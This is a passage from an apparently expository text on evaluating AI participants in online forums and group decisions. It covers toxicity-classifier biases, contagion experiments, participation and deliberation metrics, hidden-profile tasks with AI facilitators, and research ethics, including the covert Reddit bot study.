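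Jigsaw scaled its toxicity scores to a set of comments of which half were toxic. Toxic messages are much rarer in most communities, so a score of 0.7 there usually means less than a 70% chance that a message is toxic. If the scores were exactly right for Jigsaw's set, the odds that a message scoring 0.7 is toxic would be 0.7 to 0.3, or 2.33 to 1. In a forum where only 5% of messages are toxic, we would multiply these odds by 5/95, which gives 0.12 to 1, or a probability of 11%. Researchers often count the messages that score above a threshold such as 0.5 or 0.7, and many of those messages may be harmless.

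Most classifiers score each message without information about who wrote it or what it answers. Perspective disproportionately flags African-American English, so casual conversation in it can look hostile. An early version of Perspective gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". Perspective has also scored replies that oppose hate speech as hateful, and it may do the same to messages that quote an insult to complain about it. Hartmann and colleagues cite one abusive word that scored 0.97 in English and 0.10 in Hindi.

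Irony tends to cause the opposite error. In *Anyone Can Become a Troll* (Cheng, Bernstein and colleagues, 2017), two experts labelled comments by hand and counted "You sound very white, and very male. Must be nice." as trolling, although it contains no rude words.

These errors matter less if the same people discuss the same things with and without an AI, because the errors affect both scores, but they matter more if the AI changes how people write. A writing assistant might turn open insults into sarcasm, and the scores would fall while members kept hurting each other's feelings.

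The classifier also has to stay the same throughout a test. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without publishing version numbers. When researchers rescored a popular set of test prompts with a later version, 49% fewer scored above the threshold. Detoxify, an open alternative, lets researchers keep one fixed copy. But its developers trained it on Jigsaw's data, and they warn that it scores swearing as toxic whatever the writer's tone, so affectionate swearing between friends would be scored as toxic. It's worth having people label a sample of messages from each condition without telling them which condition each came from.

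### Contagion and its lookalikes

Toxicity contagion is a rise in one person's hostile messages caused by exposure to another's. Hostile messages often cluster in the same threads, but that alone doesn't show contagion. Hostile people may seek out the same threads, such as those about a politician they hate, or everyone may be reacting to the same event. A bad refereeing decision can make a hundred football fans swear within a minute, even if none of them has read the others' messages. The difference matters for an AI participant because making it more polite would reduce other people's hostility only if they were reacting to its messages.

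Cheng and colleagues, a different team from the one behind the flattery experiments, ruled out both alternative explanations by assigning people to threads at random. They recruited 667 people in the United States and first gave them a five-minute quiz, either an easy version or a hard one that put people in a worse mood. Everyone then read the same article, which argued that women should vote for Hillary Clinton in the 2016 Democratic primaries, and had to leave at least one comment. The first three comments below the article were either innocuous or hostile. The experts labelled the participants' comments without knowing who had seen what.

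| Share of comments labelled as trolling | Innocuous first comments | Hostile first comments |
|---|---|---|
| Easy quiz | 35% | 47% |
| Hard quiz | 49% | 68% |

Both effects were statistically significant. Participants could see what earlier participants in their thread had written, so the researchers ran eight separate copies of each condition so that a single outburst would not determine the result.

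The definition of trolling was broad enough to include off-topic remarks, such as a prediction that Ted Cruz had a good chance of becoming president, and 35% of posts met it even in the calmest condition. When the researchers counted negative words instead, the hostile comments still had a significant effect but the hard quiz did not. They suggest that word counts may miss sarcasm and off-topic posts, so the choice of measure can affect whether an experiment finds a cause of trolling.

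The researchers then looked for contagion in 16.5 million comments posted on CNN.com in 2012 and 2013, treating posts flagged by other users as a sign of trolling. They paired discussions of similar length on the same topic, one that began with a flagged post and one that did not. They excluded posts by the first poster, anyone who had replied to the first post, and anyone with a record of flagged or deleted posts. Users flagged 3.1% of the remaining posts in discussions that began with a flagged post, compared with 1.7% in the others.

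Leaving out people with a record makes it less likely that hostile people had just gathered in the same place. But two articles on the same topic can differ in how much they annoy readers, so the researchers also compared threads under the same article. Users flagged 9.6% of the later posts in threads that began with a flagged post, compared with 5.9% in the others. This comparison largely controls for the shared event, but the paper doesn't mention leaving out people with a record this time, so hostile users may have chosen the hostile threads. Flags are also an imperfect measure, because someone who flags one comment may read on and flag others nearby. The CNN data are therefore most useful as a sign that the experiment's result also holds outside it.

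Everyone in the experiment had to comment, so it can't show how many people would rather have left. *The Causal Effects of Political Incivility in Social Media Discussions* reports a later experiment in which participants used a social media feed whose other users were all run by GPT-4. Those who saw an uncivil version wrote more profanity and insults. They also felt less comfortable sharing their views and were less likely to comment on political posts, although they wrote more posts of their own.

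### Leaving out what the AI wrote

To find out whether an AI participant spreads hostility, researchers can have it behave one way in some threads and another way in others, and compare what everyone else writes. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, define a suitable measure, which they call the paired effect size:

$$\mu(G) = \frac{1}{|H|} \sum_{v \in H} \text{tox}(v) \qquad\qquad \Delta\mu = \mu(G_1) - \mu(G_2)$$

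*H* is the set of messages in thread *G* that the AI did not write, and tox(*v*) is the toxicity score of message *v*. The paired effect, Δμ, is the average toxicity of other participants' messages in the first version of the thread minus the average in the second.

Suppose the tool library opens a public forum, and someone asks about late fees in two threads. The AI is sarcastic in one and friendly in the other.

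| | Sarcastic AI | Friendly AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores of the AI's messages | 0.80, 0.60 | 0.05, 0.05 | |
| Scores of people's messages | 0.10, 0.30, 0.20, 0.40 | 0.10, 0.05, 0.15, 0.10 | |
| Average of all messages | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Average of people's messages | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

The paired effect is 0.15. Including the AI's own messages would more than double it, mostly because the AI was rude, which we already knew. Including them can also hide people's hostility. If a friendly AI posted six messages scoring 0.05 in a thread where four people averaged 0.25, the overall average would fall to 0.13, though the people were just as hostile.

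Wang and colleagues tested the measure only on AI agents. They simulated 200 pairs of Reddit-style threads in which the first agent to reply was either hostile or constructive. The other agents had instructions to act as ordinary engaged users. When they could read the whole thread, the hostile agent raised the toxicity of their messages by 0.27. When they saw only the latest message and a running summary, the increase was 0.17, even though every summary scored below 0.5, the usual threshold for calling a text toxic. An AI that summarizes a heated thread for latecomers might pass on some hostility in the same way, but people may copy the tone of what they read less readily than language models do.

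In a simulation, researchers can run the same thread twice and change only the first agent. People would remember the first run, so a test with people has to randomly assign the AI's behaviour across many threads and compare the averages. Those averages may understate the effect if members post in both kinds of thread, because bad moods can carry over from one thread to another. On CNN.com, people with clean records were more likely to have their next post, in a different discussion, flagged if they had posted in a thread containing someone else's flagged post (2.2% against 1.7%).

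Like an average cohesion score, the paired effect can change just because some people leave, so researchers should report how many people posted in each condition. They should also separate hostility towards the AI from hostility towards other members, since swearing at a chatbot probably does less harm than swearing at a neighbour.

### Good conversations with no measurable effect

An AI might also reduce hostility by talking to the people responsible for it. In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tried this with 893 people from seven large Reddit communities between August 2023 and April 2024. They invited people after a community had removed one of their comments and Perspective had given that comment a high score. They randomly assigned those who accepted to a private chat with a GPT-based chatbot or to a control group with no chat. Participants were unpaid.

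In the first wave, the chatbots asked people why they had written the removed comment. Some of these bots told stories or cited the community's rules. Many people found them condescending, so in the second wave the bots were more casual and asked about online behaviour in general.

| | First wave | Second wave |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the invitation | 20% | 9% |
| Conversations with hostility | 29% | 11% |
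| Conversations with self-reflection | 12% | 34% |
| Significant change in toxic behaviour | None | None |

Some people were very open with the bot. One described being lonely and reacting to rejection online with "pent-up anger and sadness". But over the next four weeks, people who had talked with a bot did not differ significantly from the control group in the average toxicity of their comments, the share of comments that scored at least 0.5, or whether moderators removed any more of their comments. They also posted about as much as before, relative to the control group.

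A developer who judged the bots by their transcripts would have seen a big improvement between the waves, but neither version had a detectable effect on what people did next. Some of the improvement in the transcripts may have come from the new invitation, since an offer to talk about online behaviour in general may attract a different 9% of people.

Foote and colleagues think the people who had good conversations may rarely have posted toxic comments, which would leave little to improve. People who had been more toxic before the experiment were indeed more likely to be hostile to the bot. Many people may also have known that their behaviour was wrong but found it hard to change. Half of the conversations had no more than three messages from each side, and the study could have missed a small effect. The experiment needed a control group because people joined just after posting one of their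 worst comments, and many would probably have behaved better over the next month without any help.

Kindness might spread too. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) gave Reddit awards, which are small badges that other users can see, to people who had written a post or comment. Software sent each award from either an account that looked human or one identified as a bot. A short message praised the recipient's logic, empathy or moral integrity, or explained that they had won a lottery. Including a control group that received nothing, the experiment had nine conditions and 2,442 observations.

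Recipients were more likely to send a thank-you message to the apparent human than to the bot, but no award made people post more over the next 12 hours. People who won the bot's lottery wrote fewer contributions (p = 0.027) and fewer words (p = 0.009) than the control group, but the researchers did not correct these figures for the number of tests. With eight kinds of award to compare with the control group, a strict correction would require a p-value below about 0.006, which neither result meets. There was also little sign that kindness spread to others. Posts by people whom the apparent human had praised for their integrity got slightly more votes, but this result is also not statistically significant after correction.

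### Counting who takes part

The tool library's forum can illustrate the usual measures of participation. Suppose its 200 members write 600 posts in 75 threads in May. Forty people post for the first time, and 10 of them post again within 30 days.

With 600 posts and 200 members, *posts per member* is 3. This average doesn't measure how many members post, because 20 enthusiasts could have written nearly everything. The share of members who posted at least once is a useful addition.

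*Return of newcomers* is the share of first-time posters who come back within a set period, here 10 of 40, or 25%. It is the closest of these measures to Jigsaw's idea of toxicity as what makes people leave. But a newcomer who gets a good answer about drill bits from the AI may have no reason to return, so researchers should compare people who came with similar questions.

*Length of threads* is the average number of posts per thread, which is 8. Longer threads are not always better. Hartmann and colleagues cite research that found toxic conversations on Twitter grew larger and deeper than others. A short thread may mean that someone got an answer or that nobody cared.

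All three measures should exclude the AI's posts, because otherwise an AI could make a declining forum look active by replying to itself. They also need a long enough follow-up period. Foote and colleagues followed people for a month, but Oda and colleagues mainly looked at the first 12 hours, and experiments with strangers in a temporary chat can't measure whether newcomers return.

### Better comments or more of them

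*AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement* (Heseltine, Bail and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in simulated social media environments. AI summaries improved the quality of people's comments without systematically raising toxicity, but people engaged less with the threads. Their comments also became more similar to the summaries. This fits the suspicion from the charity experiment that a summary can act as an anchor. Less engagement may be harmless if the summary told people what they wanted to know. It could also explain some of the improvement, since average quality would rise if summaries deterred people who would have left low-effort comments, even if nobody wrote a better comment.

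*The impact of generative AI on social media* (Møller, Romero and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite trade-off. In the experiment, 680 people in groups of five discussed cats and dogs, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income, for ten minutes each. Some groups had no AI, and the others had one of four tools based on GPT-4o: a chat assistant, conversation starters, feedback on drafts, or suggested replies.

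To measure how evenly people took part, they used normalized Shannon entropy:

$$E = -\frac{\sum_i p_i \log p_i}{\log n}$$

*p_i* is member *i*'s share of the comments, and *n* is the number of members. A score of 1 means that everyone commented equally often, and 0 means that one person wrote every comment. The score falls slowly as participation becomes less equal. If one of five members writes half the comments, another writes 20% and the other three write 10% each, the score is still 0.84.

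All four tools made comments longer. With the chat assistant, for example, the average rose from 19 to 29 words. Conversation starters made participation more equal and were the only tool that significantly raised a comment's chance of getting a reply. But people in groups with either conversation starters or the chat assistant rated each other's comments as less informative and lower in quality. Dislikes increased with every tool.

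Here too, asking users gives an incomplete picture. People's willingness to use their tool on existing platforms averaged between 3.5 and 4.0 on a 5-point scale. A company that surveyed them as writers would learn that they liked the help and would see more text in its logs, but it would have to survey them as readers to learn that the discussion had got worse. Readers may have disliked the discussion partly because they suspected others of using AI. Møller and colleagues report that participants suspected about 40% of their fellow members, compared with 14% in groups without AI.

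Improving discussion doesn't always reduce participation. In *Detecting and Enhancing Intellectual Humility in Online Political Discourse*, D'Alonzo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a tool that nudged people to acknowledge the limits of their knowledge. It increased humility without reducing the number of posts. The researchers chose humility over civility partly because people can stay civil by avoiding difficult subjects such as racism. A community that avoided these subjects would have very low toxicity scores.

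Platforms also have a financial reason to prefer engagement. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's feeds reduced the time they spent on social media and the number of adverts they saw. A company that judged an AI moderator by activity alone might therefore switch it off even though it was reducing toxicity. If the company measured only toxicity, it might keep a moderator that had made everybody too afraid to post.

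### Consent when the whole community is the subject

A person can consent to talk with an AI, but a test of contagion also scores the messages of everyone who replies, most of whom never consented. In 2025, a University of Zurich team caused an uproar by experimenting on Reddit users without their consent. Ho reports in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* that the team used 13 accounts to post about 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a community where people invite others to challenge their opinions. One account claimed to be a rape victim, and another a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The community bans undisclosed AI content. Its moderators learned of the experiment only afterwards and said they would have refused permission.

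The university's ethics committee had advised the team to inform participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but the advice was not binding. Reddit announced formal legal demands, and the researchers decided not to publish their results. Logan MacGregor, a moderator who had valued the forum as a "safe human place" for exchanging ideas, told Ho that he felt violated. Polite comments from a hidden AI can leave members feeling this way without raising a toxicity score.

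The researchers argued that people who know about an experiment don't behave as they would towards a real manipulator, who would not announce the AI. This is a serious argument in studies of covert propaganda, though it doesn't settle whether the knowledge justifies deceiving people. The argument is much weaker in product tests. If a company plans to label its AI, participants in a realistic test should see the label too. Researchers can also tell a community that the AI's behaviour will vary between threads without saying how.

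Oda and colleagues had ethics approval to give the awards but did not ask recipients for consent, and one of their two kinds of account posed as a person. They avoided sensitive topics and gave people something pleasant, so the risk was much lower than on r/changemyview. They acknowledge the deception and say collecting more data would be ethically problematic because the awards did not appear to benefit anyone.

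Foote and colleagues asked both communities and individuals for consent. They approached the moderators of 58 communities and worked with seven, and about 12% of the people they invited took part. Requiring consent limits what the results can show, since the most hostile people and the worst-run communities are probably the least likely to agree.

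## Whether a group uses what its members know

A group can be polite, close-knit and evenly balanced and still decide badly because its members never combine what they know. Researchers test for this with hidden-profile tasks, which divide the necessary facts among members. In the hiring task used by Córdova and colleagues, groups with an AI facilitator were more likely to agree on the right answer. In a larger experiment, an AI facilitator got groups to share more facts but did not improve their decisions.

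### A choice nobody can get right alone

Suppose the tool library can afford a part-time manager, and Ines, Marek and Joy have to choose among three applicants. Every strength counts equally, so the best applicant is the one with the most strengths.

| Strengths | Asha | Bruno | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known to all three volunteers | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Known only to Ines | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Known only to Marek | 1 | 0 | 0 |
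| Known only to Joy | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Visible to each volunteer | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 3 | 1 |

If they vote right away, all three will choose Bruno, although Asha is better. Even if Ines and Marek first share what they know about Asha, they will see a tie if Joy says nothing, and only Joy will be able to tell that Asha is ahead.

Groups find these tasks hard. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* (Sharika, Thaikkandi and colleagues, 2024) cites a meta-analysis of 65 studies in which groups were eight times less likely to find the best option than when every member had all the facts. Part of the reason is that a fact everyone knows has more chances to be mentioned. If each volunteer has a 50% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact that all three know has an 87.5% chance of coming up, while the chance that all three private facts about Asha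 come up is only 12.5%. Quiet members may also keep a decisive fact to themselves because they are nervous about disagreeing or are leaving the work to others.

Facts that everyone knows also get repeated more, and repetition alone can sway people. In *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks*, Fiedler, Hofferbert and Wöllert (2018) played people recordings about applicants for a room in a shared flat. One applicant had six good points and two bad ones, and another had three of each. People who heard every point once rated the stronger applicant about 60 out of 100 and the weaker one about 46. When the recording repeated the stronger applicant's bad points and the weaker one's good points, the stronger applicant got 55 and the weaker one 56. A warning to ignore the repetitions didn't help. In a second experiment, repetition greatly reduced the stronger applicant's lead but didn't eliminate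 it.

When a group agrees early, it may stop looking for facts. Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues (2021), in *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’*, describe an experiment in which 40% of groups that exchanged facts before preferences succeeded, compared with 7% of those that started with preferences. They also cite an estimate that almost half of groups would fail even if they exchanged all their information, because people discount facts that count against their first choice. Mojzisch and Schulz‐Hardt (2011), in *Process gains in group decision making*, likewise found that groups sometimes failed even when their discussion had no faults. When the discussion was at fault, the main problem seemed to be that groups shared too little information overall, rather than that they favoured facts everyone knew.

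### A right answer that the AI doesn't need

These tasks suit evaluation because the experimenter builds in the right answer, so nobody has to judge how good the decision was. The test is clearer if the AI doesn't have the answer. Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025), in *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?*, had 81 teams choose a pilot from four candidates. With a chatbot that had all the facts, 68% of teams chose correctly, compared with 28% of teams without AI. This shows that a well-informed adviser helps, but not that people made better use of their own knowledge.

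Other teams had two people and a chatbot that was given only the facts a third member would have had. These teams mentioned 58% of the unshared facts, compared with 39% in teams without AI, but only 29% of the teams chose the right candidate. The chatbot recommended a wrong candidate because its facts were incomplete, and people trusted it less than the chatbot that had all the facts.

It also helps to test people who have all the facts, since even they make mistakes. In a check with human groups, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) found in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* that 12.5% of answers were right before discussion and 38.5% afterwards, compared with 60.4% when people had all the facts from the start. Discussion closed only about half of the gap. Across 15 models, groups of AI agents averaged 30.1% when the facts were split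 up, while single agents with all the facts averaged 80.7%. The agents often failed to ask what others might know, so a facilitator built on such a model may need explicit instructions to ask.

### More facts, but no better decisions

In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) had 281 groups of five choose which of three fictional cities should host a sporting event. Across all the facts, with one point for each good fact and minus one for each bad fact, Eldoron scored 6, Myloria 2 and Cragnio 0. But the facts each member received gave Myloria 3 points and Eldoron only 1 or 2, so everyone had reason to favour Myloria at first.

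The groups talked for ten minutes. Some had no help, and some saw one message encouraging everyone to share what they knew. The rest had a facilitator, either an extra participant or OpenAI's GPT-4o, which posted every 90 seconds. Neither kind of facilitator was given any of the facts.

| | No help | One message | Human | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every member added a new fact | 39% | 44% | 47% | 61% |
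| Facts mentioned favoured Eldoron | 60% | 48% | 47% | 63% |
| Group chose Eldoron | 31% | 21% | 30% | 23% |

Groups with GPT-4o mentioned about three more of the 30 facts than groups with no help. The gain seems to have come mainly from the least active members, since the most active member of each group contributed no more new facts than before. GPT-4o spoke directly to a member in 68% of its messages, while human facilitators did so in 25% of theirs.

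The differences in what groups chose are not statistically significant. Most groups with GPT-4o mentioned enough facts to identify Eldoron, but fewer than a quarter chose it. Facts about Myloria were nearly twice as strongly linked to the decision as facts about Eldoron, which suggests people held on to their first favourite.

### Deciding when to speak

The two-stage facilitator that Córdova and colleagues built for their hiring task can ask for facts, summarize the discussion, encourage a quiet member to speak, or play devil's advocate by arguing for a candidate the group is about to reject.

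The software checks the chat every ten seconds for new messages. When it finds one, OpenAI's GPT-5 scores each possible intervention from 0 to 100 for how helpful it would be at that moment. Under its instructions, a summary scores higher when people are discussing several things at once, and a nudge scores higher when someone hasn't spoken in the last eight to ten lines. Devil's advocacy scores higher when people agree quickly without objections. Any intervention scores lower if one of the same kind was made recently.

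In the second stage, GPT-5 writes a message of under 75 words, but only if the highest score is above 70. For example, if all three members quickly agree on a candidate and the scores are 40 for a summary, 30 for a nudge and 85 for devil's advocacy, the AI argues for a different candidate. If somebody posts while the AI is preparing its message, the software discards the message and starts again.

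The researchers based the threshold on their scoring guide and tried it on pilot chats. *When Should AI Chime In?* (Wang, 2026) provides a benchmark for checking such choices against people's views, with 1,091 judgments by 89 participants about when, if ever, a given AI message should have appeared in their own group chat. But members may not welcome an objection just as they are about to agree, even if that is when it would help most.

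The AI had no information about how the candidates had scored, but when it addressed the whole group, its instructions listed which topics each member had private information about. A facilitator in a real meeting might lack this advantage. According to Nicholson and colleagues, making it clearer who knows what has improved both information sharing and decisions in earlier research.

### Arguing the other side

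Devil's advocacy has a mixed record in human groups. Nicholson and colleagues describe one experiment in which it improved decisions but caused more personal friction. In another, each member had to argue for a different candidate, which brought out more unshared facts without improving the decision.

An AI can raise objections so that no member has to come into conflict with the others. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a junior member of a group with an AI devil's advocate felt less isolated, saying "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion". Another junior member thought it better to save the effort if the outcome would be the same. Some friction may also remain, since Yan and colleagues found that a contrarian AI made people feel less safe in a creative task.

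We can't tell how much the devil's advocate messages contributed to the better decisions in the hiring experiment. Most participants saw at least one, but nearly all of them also saw a summary, and no group received only one kind of intervention.

### More right answers or more agreement?

Córdova and colleagues counted a group as right only if all three members voted for the best candidate. They also report how much the AI raised the odds of a unanimous vote for anyone, which implies the following numbers of groups:

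| | No AI | Private AI for each member | One shared AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All chose the best candidate | 15 | 26 | 26 |
| All chose the same wrong candidate | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| Members disagreed | 23 | 9 | 8 |

Of the groups that agreed, 65% were right without AI, compared with 70% with private AIs and 68% with a shared one. The AI got many more groups to agree but hardly changed how often an agreement was correct. The additional agreements are still useful if a divided group can't hire anyone, because most of them were on the right person. But some of the divided groups probably had two votes for the best candidate, and a committee that decides by majority would have got those right without AI.

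### Private and public messages

The private and shared AIs led to the same number of correct decisions, but perhaps in different ways. Groups with a shared AI mentioned an average of 2.3 facts about the best candidate that only one member had known, compared with 1.7 without AI. Groups with private AIs averaged 1.9, not a significant increase, but they repeated widely known facts only about half as often as groups without AI, after allowing for the amount of discussion. Neither measure differed significantly between the two AI versions.

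After the discussion, all three members had enough information to identify the best candidate in 15 groups without AI, 19 with a shared AI and 12 with private AIs. Fuller sharing therefore can't easily explain the success of the private version. Córdova and colleagues suggest that private messages may have helped people accept facts that went against their first choice. Luck may also have played a part. In 11 groups with AI, the facts mentioned didn't give any member enough information to identify the best candidate, but 6 of those groups still chose that person unanimously.

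Participants rated the shared AI higher on all eight usability questions, and seven of the differences were significant. The largest gap was 0.56 points on a 5-point scale, for the feeling of collaborating with the AI. One person disliked that the private AI "had different responses for every group member". By contrast, in the slogan-writing experiment by Do and colleagues, a private message to a quiet member had caused less embarrassment than a public one.

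### Why the two experiments disagree

| | Alsobay and colleagues | Córdova and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | 281 groups of five | 138 groups of three |
| Facts in total | 30 | 30 |
| Members' own facts favoured | The same wrong city | A different candidate each |
| Rule for the best option | Apparently not stated | Most "exceptional" ratings |
| Pay | Flat | Bonus if all chose correctly |
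| AI | GPT-4o, every 90 seconds | GPT-5, when a score passed 70 |
| Counted as right | Majority reported the best city | All voted for the best candidate |
| Right without AI | 31% | 33% |
| Right with AI | 23% | 57% |

The total number of facts was the same, so it can't explain the difference. Chance could explain it, but that is unlikely. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of the AI runs from about −23 to +6 percentage points in the city experiment, and from about +7 to +41 in the hiring experiment if we combine its two AI versions.

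How the researchers counted success probably matters. In the hiring task, half of the groups without AI ended up divided, so an AI that encouraged agreement could raise the score a lot. In the city task, everyone reported the same group decision in 254 of the 281 groups, which left little disagreement to resolve, although members were asked for the group's choice and may have privately disagreed with it. Counting majority votes in the hiring experiment would show how much of its gain depends on requiring unanimity.

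The hiring task was also easier in some ways. One member's own facts pointed to the best candidate, so the group had an advocate for the right answer from the start. Participants also knew exactly what made a candidate the best. A group that chose Myloria, by contrast, may have judged that one serious drawback outweighed several small advantages, which isn't necessarily a mistake.

These differences are harder to separate from the effects of a newer model, better timing and devil's advocacy, since they all changed at once. Groups in the city experiment often had the facts they needed and failed to use them, so an AI that was only better at drawing out facts might not have helped much. Running the newer facilitator on the city task, with a stated scoring rule for half of the groups, would test two of the main explanations. Alsobay and colleagues have released their software and data, which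 should make this easier.

### What ratings and participation scores miss

In the city experiment, ratings and participation scores would have made the AI look better than it was. People rated GPT-4o as better than the human facilitators at drawing out and summarizing information, but also as more distracting. With GPT-4o, more groups heard something new from every member, but their decisions were no better. Members didn't notice a problem, and between 77% and 80% wanted to work with the same group again, with no significant difference between conditions.

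In the hiring experiment, by contrast, the Gini coefficient for words per member was about 0.19 with or without AI, and people rated their group's discussion about the same. An evaluator who relied on these measures would have missed the large rise in correct unanimous decisions.

However, most real decisions have no known right answer. If the tool library hires Bruno, nobody will find out how Asha would have done. So hidden-profile tasks are better for testing an AI before release than for monitoring it in use. During use, researchers could ask members privately what they know before a real meeting, then count how many of those facts come up. Across the 65 studies, groups that pooled more of their unshared facts tended to make better decisions (r = 0.56), but the city experiment shows that an AI can increase sharing without improving the choice.

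The participants in both experiments were also strangers with no obvious reason to hide anything. If Marek wants his friend Bruno to get the job, he may keep quiet about Asha's strengths even if an AI asks about them. If Ines wants a manager who is good with people while Joy wants one who can balance the books, they may still disagree even after the group has shared every fact.

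## The quality of deliberation

Unlike a hidden-profile task, the question of whether the tool library should charge late fees has no built-in right answer. The answer depends on how much the volunteers care about waiting times, members who are short of money, and their own time on Saturday mornings. Researchers study such questions by scoring how people argue or by testing whether people's choices fit their reasons. In one large experiment, people argued better if they had spent a few minutes alone with a chatbot before the discussion, even though the chatbot took no part in the discussion itself.

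### Scoring what people say

Political theorists use "deliberation" for discussion in which people give reasons, listen and are willing to change their minds. *Measuring Political Deliberation* (Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2003) introduced the Discourse Quality Index (DQI) to measure how closely a discussion meets this ideal. Its standard comes from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who holds that a rule is valid only if everyone it might affect accepts its consequences, and that people should reach this agreement through argument.

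Coders score one speech at a time, or one message in a chat. They skip anything that doesn't contain a demand, meaning a proposal about what the group should or shouldn't do. Suppose Marek proposes a late fee of £1 a day because members wait weeks for popular tools. Joy answers, "No late fees. That's a terrible idea." Ines writes:

"A fee is a fair suggestion, and Marek is right that people wait too long for the drill. But a fee would drive away members who are short of money, and they need us most because they can't buy their own tools. Chasing small debts would also take desk time we need for repairs. Could we charge only people who ignore two reminders?"

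| Item | Codes | Joy | Ines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation | 0 = disruptive interruption, 1 = none | 1 | 1 |
| Level of justification | 0 = no reason, 1 = incomplete reason or mere illustration, 2 = one complete reason, 3 = two or more | 0 | 3 |
| Content of justification | 0 = a group's interests, 1 = neutral, 2a = the greatest good for the most people, 2b = helping the worst off | 1 | 0 and 2b |
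| Respect for the groups a policy would help | 0 = only negative remarks, 1 = neutral, 2 = a positive remark | 1 | 1 |
| Respect for others' demands | Same codes | 0 | 2 |
| Respect for counterarguments | 0 = ignores them, 1 = disparages them, 2 = neutral, 3 = values them | 0 | 3 |
| Constructive politics | 0 = sticks to a position, 1 = compromise on a different issue, 2 = compromise on this one | 0 | 2 |

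Before adding up the seven items, Steenbergen and colleagues drop any that never vary in a given debate or don't correlate with the rest, and they replace the content codes with one point for any appeal to the common good. When they tested the index on a 1998 debate about women's issues in the British House of Commons, only level of justification, common good and respect for groups remained, giving a maximum score of 6. On that version Joy scores 1 and Ines 5. Nobody has established what counts as a high score, as Bächtiger and Lindell point out, so the index is mainly useful for comparing discussions.

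Two of the index's inventors coded the debate independently and agreed on 461 of 504 judgments, or 91.5%. Some of those judgments were easy because no speaker complained about an interruption and none offered a compromise. They agreed 73% of the time on the level of justification.

The DQI leaves out sincerity, which Habermas considers essential, because coders can't observe it. For example, Ines could write her message without considering Marek's proposal at all.

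### Do people's choices fit their reasons?

The Deliberative Reason Index (DRI), which Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2023) present in *How Deliberation Happens*, doesn't use the transcript at all. Members fill in a private survey before and after the discussion. They rate 20 to 40 statements about the issue, called considerations, such as "Late fees punish people with chaotic lives". They also rank a few options for what to do. For each pair of members, researchers calculate how strongly their ratings correlate and how strongly their rankings correlate. If the group understands the issue in the same way, two people should agree about the options roughly as much as they agree about the considerations. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, gives a formula equivalent to this:

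$$\text{DRI} = 1 - \frac{2}{m} \sum_{i<j} |c_{ij} - p_{ij}|$$

*c_ij* is the correlation between the considerations of members *i* and *j*, *p_ij* is the correlation between their preferences, and *m* is the number of pairs. The index is 1 if the two correlations match for every pair. It is 0 if they differ by 0.5 on average, which is about what random answers produce.

| Pair | Before: considerations, preferences | Gap | After: considerations, preferences | Gap |
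|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines and Marek | 0.6, −0.4 | 1.0 | 0.7, 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Ines and Joy | 0.2, 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.0, −0.1 | 0.1 |
| Marek and Joy | 0.4, −0.1 | 0.5 | −0.1, −0.4 | 0.3 |
| DRI | | −0.2 | | 0.6 |

In this invented example, Ines and Marek at first agree on most considerations but rank the options very differently. After talking, they want similar things for similar reasons, while Joy wants something else because she sees the issue differently. The DRI has risen, but overall agreement about what to do has not, since the average correlation between preferences is 0 both before and after.

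Niemeyer and colleagues found that the index rose in 16 of 19 deliberative forums, most of them groups of ordinary citizens. The largest rise, from −0.07 to 0.49, was in a citizens' jury on a road through the Daintree rainforest in Australia. In a Swedish study, the index rose in two groups that deliberated but not in a control group that only answered the survey twice.

A high DRI doesn't mean that a group's beliefs are true, and three people with identical opinions would score 1 without discussing anything. But the DRI measures something that the DQI can miss, because talk can be polite and well argued without raising the DRI much. Flechtner had groups of five AI agents deliberate on topics from twelve citizens' assemblies. Software based on the DQI scored their talk at 2.94 out of 4, compared with 2.98 for people at a European forum. Even when the agents had detailed instructions on how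 to deliberate, their DRI rose by only about 0.03, compared with 0.10 in the human assemblies. The confidence intervals overlap, so this gap is less certain than the averages suggest. These agents had started with about a third of the diversity of opinion found among people, and they rarely defended incompatible positions.

### A chatbot that left before the discussion

In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested whether a private conversation with an AI prepares people to deliberate. (This team, mostly at Google DeepMind, is not the one that tested AI agents on hidden profiles.) They put 1,173 people in the United States into 391 groups of three. Each group discussed one of three policies: live facial recognition by the police, an end to federal funding for public broadcasters, or work requirements for Medicaid, the public health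 insurance for people on low incomes.

Everyone read a neutral briefing and then spent seven minutes on one of three activities. In 128 groups, each member talked privately with a chatbot called the AI Reflector. In 132 groups, members reflected in writing on their own, and in 131 they watched an unrelated video. Both kinds of reflection covered what people thought and why, what they knew and what they only assumed, and how an opponent might reason. The chatbot had instructions to stay neutral and keep its replies to two or three sentences. When one person said that people who want government help should contribute to society, the chatbot asked how a work requirement would operate in practice, and the person admitted to having no idea.

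The groups then discussed their policy by text for ten minutes, with no AI present. An AI coder scored each relevant message on a version of the DQI that replaces participation with engagement, meaning whether a message responds to what others have said. The table gives the differences between conditions in standard deviations (Cohen's d).

| Comparison | All groups | Members on both sides | No opposing views |
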